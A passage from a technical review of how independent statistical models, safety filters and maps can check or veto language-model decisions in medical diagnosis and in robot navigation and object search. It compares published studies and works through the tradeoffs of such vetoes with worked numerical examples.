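The two DDXPlus tests give MoBayes an advantage, though, because its tables came from 1.03 million records of the same synthetic population as the test patients. No hospital could match that. For AgentClinic, a language model wrote the tables. In a larger AgentClinic test of 100 patients, MoBayes diagnosed 70 correctly, while a rival system, MEDDxAgent, diagnosed 80 correctly when it had the list of possible diseases. In another comparison, one language model supplied both the tables and the test patients. MoBayes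 only matched that model's accuracy on the cases MoBayes diagnosed, but at about a tenth of the cost per token.

The separation does not remove the language model's mistakes either. On the first test, the same Bayesian engine was right for 56% of patients with one language model and 78% with another, so accuracy depends heavily on how well the language model handles the conversation.

Replacing the language model's judgement with the domain model's makes sense when the domain model is clearly more accurate and its tables cover the likely diseases. With a veto, the language model can still suggest a disease missing from the tables or use a remark that the patient volunteers. MoBayes uses such a remark only if it answers the current question.

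Kesmen and colleagues did not test a veto, but their first test allows a rough comparison. Suppose a gate accepts Gemini's diagnosis only when MoBayes gives the same one, and that when both are wrong, they name the same disease half the time. For 100 patients:

| Arrangement | Accepted | Right | Wrong | Left to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoBayes decides alone | 96 | 78 | 18 | 4 |
| Veto, independent failures | 50 | 47 | 3 | 50 |
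| Veto, greatest possible overlap | 69 | 60 | 9 | 31 |

With either degree of overlap, the veto is better only if a wrong diagnosis is more than about three times as bad as a referral to a clinician. That is plausible when the treatment is dangerous, but less so when the illness is minor.

Comparisons on hand-picked cases can overstate the case for replacing language models with statistical classifiers. In *DiagnoLLM* (2025), a statistical classifier was right on 89% of a set of Alzheimer's samples, and a language model was right on 39%. The researchers had chosen samples whose data conflicted with a simple rule that the language model tended to apply. All the samples were positive, so a program that always answered "Alzheimer's" would have scored 100%.

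### Clinical rules that must pass a statistical test

Statistical screening can also veto a language model's ideas before they reach patients. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026), language models propose yes-or-no rules for bedside checklists. Ordinary software then rejects rules that break the permitted format, fail statistical screening on patient data or duplicate other rules. Each rule on the final checklist is worth one point.

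One checklist predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis. It gives a point for each of these:

- lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value;
- lung function at or below 30%;
- a fall of at least 15% from the best value in five years;
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home.

Two points mean high risk. Anyone at or below 30% meets both of the first two rules, so severe lung disease alone is enough for a high-risk score.

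On eight prediction tasks using hospital records, the method matched or beat earlier ways of building such scores. On two other tasks with outside validation, it separated high-risk from low-risk patients better than established guideline scores did.

This is a favourable setting for a veto. The records contain outcomes, so the check can use evidence that the language model lacks. The software can test each rule on many patients' records without delaying anyone's care. But if the language model proposed 1,000 useless rules, about 50 would pass a single test at the usual 5% significance level. The final score must therefore come from patients whose records the researchers did not use to screen the rules or choose among them. A rule that matters only for a rare disease could also fail because the data contain too few cases.

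### Agreement among models is a weaker check

Looking for disagreement between language models takes less work than building a domain model, but it can miss errors. The study of unanimous medical answers showed that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong.

Wang and colleagues tried to find these errors by having the model search for documents that contradicted its answer and then answer again. Depending on the test, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. They then combined this method with a measure of whether the model's reasons supported one another, and used both to select about 55% of the unanimous questions in one data set for the model to answer. The error rate on the selected questions was 9.0%, down from 13.4%. Applied to all 746 unanimous questions, the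 combined method would withhold about 63 wrong answers and 270 right ones.

Disagreement works much better in transcription. Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, ran eight speech recognition systems on about eight hours of medical teaching videos and compared the words with a human-corrected transcript. They flagged a word as high-risk if at most three systems agreed with the majority version:

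| Words flagged | Share of all words | Flagged words that were wrong | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most three systems agree | 2.8% | 56.3% | about 25% |
| At most six systems agree | 28.6% | about 21% | 93.7% |

More than half of the high-risk flags marked real errors, but they missed about three-quarters of all errors. The broader flag caught nearly all of them, but it also raised about four false alarms for every error.

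All eight systems agreed on only 78 of the 4,914 errors. This may be partly because they were different systems transcribing the same recording, whereas Wang and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly. The true number of shared errors may be higher, because the only annotator sometimes consulted the majority transcript and may have accepted some of its mistakes.

Disagreement can also reflect a difference in caution. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three recent models the same information about simulated patients and let them diagnose, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of 200 situations. Even with all the evidence available, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half the cases. A gate that treated every such disagreement as a warning would send most patients to a clinician.

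A second language model's probabilities cannot replace a domain model either. In *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues used a small language model to measure how predictable each proposed diagnosis was, given the case. A correct diagnosis scored better than an incorrect one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, but it did not reliably score better than the strongest incorrect one. Because the score measures how predictable the words are, it may also penalise diseases with unfamiliar names.

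A domain model built from patient records can do better because it adds information about what happened to similar patients. That advantage disappears when there are few similar patients.

### Rare diseases and unusual patients

A population model gives low probabilities to uncommon diseases, so its vetoes are most likely to block correct diagnoses for people who have them. Feldman and colleagues found the same bias toward common diseases in some of DXplain's misses. When symptoms such as fever and chills fit many diseases weakly, DXplain ranks the common ones first. It also ranked aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, too low for a patient with three weeks of chest pain, because it counted the duration too heavily against that diagnosis. A gate using the same ranking could have vetoed a correct warning about a condition that is often fatal without treatment.

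Average results can hide this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have rare diseases and the rest have common ones. The planner correctly diagnoses 30 of the rare cases and 860 of the common ones. If the gate wrongly vetoes 24 of those 30 diagnoses (80%) and 43 of those 860 (5%), its overall false veto rate is still only 7.5%.

The threshold should therefore depend on the proposed action. If missing a disease is 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary blood test, the gate should veto the test only when the chance of disease is below about 0.1%. A risky operation for the same disease would need a much higher probability, so a gate that used the same threshold for both plans would be wrong for at least one of them.

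Abstention does not solve the problem if the patient's disease is missing from the model. Suppose a Bayesian engine contains only two diseases, equally common, and the patient has a third. The findings would occur in one in 1,000 patients with the first disease and one in 20,000 with the second. The engine would give the first disease a probability of 95%, although it explains the findings very badly. Kesmen and colleagues acknowledge that MoBayes can diagnose only the diseases in its tables and call abstention a safety valve, but in this example the probability would be too high to trigger abstention. The engine needs an "other disease" category or a separate test of how well any disease fits.

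Drug models have a similar limit. *Vancomycert* (2026) verifies doses of the antibiotic vancomycin against a model that treats the body as a single compartment, although more accurate models exist. The proof covers only patients whose bodies handle the drug as the model assumes.

Language models' errors with unusual patients weaken the case for exempting those patients from the veto. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 language models and found that errors were most pronounced when a patient's details should have weakened or switched off a familiar drug risk. One rule called for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol only in severe kidney impairment. A model first gave the right answer for a patient with moderate impairment, then reverted to the general warning. A risk score with no variable for the relevant detail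 would make the same mistake, and the gate would accept the plan. MoBayes also held up better on rare diseases than language models working alone, as long as those diseases were in its tables.

A safer design shows the conflict to a clinician. *NSIDDx* (2026), a diagnostic system for places with few resources, displays the language model's reasoning beside a separate score that may contradict it, and suppresses neither. Some versions of DXplain list the leading rare diseases separately so that common diseases cannot displace them from the screen.

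A system can also require a check for dangerous conditions, however improbable they are. Ma, Giuffrè and colleagues (2026), in *A safety-oriented hypothetico-deductive framework for AI-assisted differential diagnosis*, built such a check from language model components. In 78% of the published emergency cases tested, the system's top three diagnoses included at least one condition that physicians considered too dangerous to miss, compared with 52% for the language model alone. The system has no independent probability model, so the result supports adding dangerous possibilities but is not evidence about vetoing unlikely ones.

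## Evidence from navigation and robot object search

Researchers can run a robot's indoor navigation task hundreds of times in simulation and measure how an override changes the result. The best evidence concerns collisions. Evidence about where to search for an object is weaker because, in most object-search systems, the language model supplies the probabilities and no independent model checks them.

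### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SayCan, a kitchen robot system. A language model estimates how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step. A value function, a model trained by trial and error, estimates each skill's chance of success in the current situation. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, carries out the skill with the highest product and repeats the process.

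Suppose somebody asks for a sponge and there is none in view. With invented numbers:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The language model gives its highest probability to picking up the sponge, but the near-zero chance of success puts that skill last. This is a soft veto, because a high enough language model probability can still outweigh it. If the model gave 0.98 to picking up the sponge and 0.01 to each alternative, picking it up would score 0.020 against 0.009 for the next-best skill, and the robot would try to pick up a sponge that wasn't there.

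SayCan could also produce a hard veto. For picking up objects, Ahn and colleagues rescaled the value function so that anything at or below 0.2 became 0 and anything at or above 0.5 became 1. This value was multiplied by the skill's usefulness score, so a value of 0 made the combined score 0 however useful the skill was rated. Other skills were barely checked. Putting an object down always scored 1. The printed formula for going somewhere also always equals 1, apparently because of a misprint. The version they probably intended would give 0.95 for a five-metre trip.

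In a mock kitchen, human raters judged 85 of SayCan's 101 plans correct with the value functions and 68 without them. The gain was largest for instructions that depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it was already holding a can. Correct plans for these rose from two to seven out of 11. But another version produced 75 correct plans without any value function, by letting the language model write its plan freely and using software to match each step to the nearest skill. The value functions also caused 35% of SayCan's remaining errors. Ahn and colleagues do not report how often the value functions blocked a good action.

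The value functions were largely independent of the language model because they learned from simulated attempts at each skill and received the camera image, while the language model received only text. A current vision-language planner can detect from the image that there is no sponge on the counter, so the same check would probably add less today.

Most newer navigation systems work differently. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) describes vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements, and systems in which a vision-language model chooses a waypoint and a conventional controller drives there. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) found that, across 27 scenes, paths kept to safe ground better when the model gave only general advice than when it generated the paths itself.

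*VAMOS* (2025) is closer to SayCan because it pairs a vision-language planner with a separate traversability function, which estimates where the robot can go. By contrast, *Learning Language-Conditioned Traversability Representations for Adaptive Visual Navigation* (2026) trains its traversability estimate together with the path planner, so the estimate is not an independent check on the path.

### When the language model supplies the probabilities

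Other systems reverse SayCan's division of labour. The language model estimates where an object is likely to be, and an ordinary planning algorithm decides where to go. Paudel, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments*, tested this in 150 simulated homes. The robot knew the layout and the furniture but not what each piece of furniture held. The planner looked for the search order with the lowest expected travel cost:

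expected cost of a place = distance to it + (1 − probability that the object is there) × expected cost of continuing

Suppose a language model estimates a 30% chance that the object is on a counter 3 m away and a 70% chance that it is in a wardrobe 12 m away, and the two are 12 m apart. Using these estimates, the robot would travel an average of 3 + 0.7 × 12 = 11.4 m if it started at the counter and 15.6 m if it started at the wardrobe. The language model might go straight to the wardrobe because it is more likely, and the planner would correct that mistake. But if the true probability for the counter is only 5%, the averages are 14.4 m starting at the counter and 12.6 m starting at the wardrobe. The planner would still choose the counter, because its only estimate is the language model's 30%.

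The average navigation costs were:

| Who chose the next place | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, detailed prompt A | 242 | 225 |
| Planner, detailed prompt B | 252 | 216 |
| Planner, minimal prompt | 264 | 266 |
| Language model | 275 | 233 |

A robot that always went to the nearest unsearched place, without a language model, had a cost of 354.

With its best prompt, the planner reduced the cost by 11.8% for GPT-5 Mini and 7.6% for Gemini, compared with letting the language model choose directly. This comparison favours the planner because its result is the best of three prompts, while the language model choosing directly had only one. Averaged over its three prompts, the planner's cost was 8% lower with GPT-5 Mini and about 1% higher with Gemini.

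The Gemini results show that planning cannot correct bad probabilities. The planner and the homes were the same for all three prompts, yet the cost was 23% higher with the minimal prompt, which did not describe the house, than with the best one. With the minimal prompt's probabilities, the planner did 14% worse than Gemini did when choosing without the planner from a full description.

In five searches, a physical robot travelled an average of about 15 m with the planner and 21 m when the language model chose, but one search for a wallet accounted for nearly half of the total difference. In all these tests, the distances came from a map and the probabilities came only from the language model.

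Miura (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, measured how much better an independent source could be than a language model at guiding a robot to an object within a single room. Miura built one probability map from real room layouts and others from layouts that two open-weight language models had generated. Both kinds of map reduced the area a robot would search, compared with treating every spot as equally likely. But the maps from Qwen3.5-27B achieved only 14% to 32% of the reduction that real layouts gave, depending on the room type, and those from Gemma-4-31B achieved 10% to 23%. Smoothing the maps narrowed the gap, but the real layouts still required the least searching in every type of room.

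The wording of the prompt strongly affected where the models put furniture. In real living rooms, the share of objects near a wall was 16 percentage points lower than random placement would give. When Miura asked Qwen to walk through an imagined living room and list what was there, the share was 26 points lower than random. When the prompt said to walk along the walls, the share was 19 points higher than random.

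The models were better at judging which objects belong in which kind of room, so they may do better at choosing between a kitchen and a bedroom. A map built from real layouts could serve as a domain model that vetoes plans, but Miura did not test this use.

A robot can also correct a bad estimate by looking. *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (Kim, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCo-TAMP, in which GPT-4o gives each room and surface an initial probability and a Bayesian filter updates it after every look. If GPT-4o gives a shelf a 70% probability and the robot sees the whole shelf without detecting the object, the probability falls to about 2%, given the 1% error rates the team assumed. If the robot can see only half the shelf, the probability falls to 54%.

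In simulated homes, CoCo-TAMP took 62.7% less time to plan and carry out tasks than a version that started with equal probabilities and ignored which objects tend to be together. On a physical robot, the time fell from 365 to 100 seconds. The simulated homes had objects in common-sense places, which favours a language model's guesses, so the team also placed objects at random in five homes. The versions with Bayesian updates finished every task there, while versions in which GPT-4o updated the probabilities itself exceeded the limit of 100 replans in three of the five homes. The robot's observations are independent of the language model, but the initial probabilities and the measure of which objects belong together are not.

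In *LMPath*, Diller, Cladera and colleagues (2026) use a language model to draw a search map for a drone. GPT-4o-mini lists places where the target is likely to be, such as car parks and driveways for a car, and the vision model SAM 3 marks them on satellite images. The team ran 50 simulated searches in each of two environments. The drone found the car sooner on LMPath's route than on a route that covered the whole area evenly in 66% of searches in one environment and 88% in the other. The paper's claim to outperform the baseline "by up to 88.0%" refers to this share of searches, not to the time saved. The drone flew the same LMPath route in every search of an environment, so the test covers many cars but only two LMPath routes.

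SAM 3 provides separate evidence of where the car parks are, but the assumption that cars are in car parks comes only from the language model. For large areas, LMPath can also delete every waypoint below a threshold. The language model's own map then acts as a veto, and the drone will never find a target in the deleted places. On one test flight searching for buildings, the drone skipped large sections of forest.

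*Spatial-Semantic Reasoning using Large Language Models for Efficient UAV Search Operations* compared a drone guided by a language model with one that swept the area back and forth. The guided drone found the object in all 60 simulated flights and the sweeping drone in 47 of 60. When both succeeded, the guided drone was 25% to 36% faster on average, depending on the object. But for one of the three objects, the instruction already named the area where the object was. This system has no independent source of probabilities either.

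A program that is separate from the language model can still depend on it. *Distilling LLM Prior to Flow Model for Generalizable Agent's Imagination* (2025) trains a model to predict where unseen objects are, using training data that includes a language model's estimates of which objects occur together.

### Overriding the planner to prevent collisions

Pham and colleagues most clearly measured what happens when a separate check overrides a navigation planner. They tested agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings, and added a guard that uses depth images and the agent's movement history. The guard vetoes a forward step if it would leave less than 5 cm of clearance, or if the agent has already got stuck at that position and heading. It then turns the agent towards a clear path, moves it one step and returns control to it.

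In simulations where a collision stopped the agent, the guard eliminated 62% to 98% of collision steps across five agents and raised task success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. It left task success unchanged when the simulator let agents slide along walls, but raised the share of collision-free successes by 4.1 to 12.4 points. Testing the guard only in a simulator with sliding would therefore underestimate its value to a robot that can get stuck.

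This guard compares a distance with a fixed limit rather than calculating a probability, but two findings matter for probability vetoes. Depth and movement history predicted collisions better than the agents' own scores did, which supports using evidence from outside the planner. The agents also rarely had a safe alternative close to their preferred action, so choosing again from the same list, as SayCan does, would have helped little. The guard therefore needed its own fallback action.

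To avoid trapping an agent, the guard lets flagged steps through after three consecutive depth vetoes, or after 12 in an episode. In a preliminary run with one agent, it made at most nine depth vetoes in any episode and at most three in at least 95% of episodes. The agents reached the limit of 12 in at most 3% of episodes. These limits are reasonable in a simulator, but a physical robot at the top of a staircase should not move forward just because the guard has already stopped it three times.

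When the guard vetoed a step because the agent had been stuck there before, the step would nearly always have caused a collision. Vetoes based on depth images are more sensitive to how the guard is designed. Task success fell when the guard combined eight depth images instead of using only the latest one. Old images can retain obstacles that are no longer in view, which may have caused needless vetoes.

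More elaborate checks don't always work better. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tested safety filters on a simulated humanoid robot. The planner was a conventional waypoint controller, so the results concern the filters and not language models. Some filters also used a world model, which learns to predict how the robot's surroundings will change:

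| Filter's sensors | Success | Collisions | Success with world model | Collisions with world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55% | 49% | – | – |
| Camera | 72% | 30% | 74% | 27% |
| Laser scanner | 79% | 20% | 75% | 23% |
| Both | 79% | 18% | 82% | 19% |

Every filter helped, but adding the world model made the laser filter slightly worse on both measures.

A filter can also stop a robot needlessly. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), a language model turns spoken or written safety instructions into limits on a robot's movement. When the vision system marked too large an area around an object the robot had to avoid, the robot could freeze. The filter enforces these limits separately, but a misread instruction would give it the wrong limits.

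*Dear LLaVA, Please Drive* (2026) describes a robot that stops when its planner's predicted collision probability exceeds 0.5. If the aim is to minimize expected harm, that threshold is right only if a needless stop is as bad as a collision. The robot succeeded in 23 of 35 real-world trials and failed the safety criterion in ten. The same system produces both the probability and the path, so an error in reading the scene could affect both.

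*CARE* (2025) adds a separate collision-avoidance module and reports up to 100% fewer collisions on three types of robot. The module uses the camera image and needs no additional sensor, so glare could mislead both it and the planner. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) combines a vision-language-action planner with a lower layer that measures distances to obstacles and restricts the robot's path. This architecture guarantees collision avoidance under stated assumptions.

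A planner can also use a map to catch instructions that mention things that don't exist. In *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, a planner that could look up objects on a map rejected 92.5% of such instructions, compared with 82.5% for the system with explicit risk scores. The system with risk scores rejected more of the contradictory instructions, 96.7% compared with 86.7%. But a third planner, without the risk scores, made the most correct decisions overall (85.0%), largely because it did better on ordinary tasks, an advantage that testing only with faulty instructions would have missed.

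### Vetoes on where to look

Researchers can see almost immediately whether a collision check was right. When the check accepts a step, the robot either hits something or doesn't, and in a simulator researchers can also try the steps it vetoed. A few hours of simulated movement can therefore provide thousands of cases for estimating how often the check misses collisions and how often it vetoes safe steps.

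A veto on a search location often gets no such feedback. Suppose a gate vetoes the kitchen in 100 searches, and the object is there in ten of them. The robot searches the other rooms and finds the object in the other 90 searches. A builder who counts only successful searches would conclude that every veto was right.

This problem is smaller if a veto postpones a place instead of excluding it. Paudel and colleagues' planner searches every place if necessary, so the robot always finds an object that is there. The software can then calculate how far the robot would have travelled if the planner had used different probabilities. The team used these distances to choose among prompts, language models and search methods. Over 100 searches, the robot travelled 6.5% less on average than with a standard method that learned only from the options it had tried.

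A builder could use the same calculation to estimate how much distance a veto saved or wasted. The calculation assumes that the object was only where the robot found it. If there was another mug in a cupboard that the robot never opened, the calculation would overestimate the length of a route through that cupboard.

If a search may end before the robot has tried every place, the builder can send robots to a random sample of vetoed places. If they check 200 and find the object in ten, about 5% of the vetoes were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 9%. A household robot looking for keys can easily make these checks. In a search for a missing person, they would take drones away from more promising areas, so a team would have to do most of the testing on past cases.
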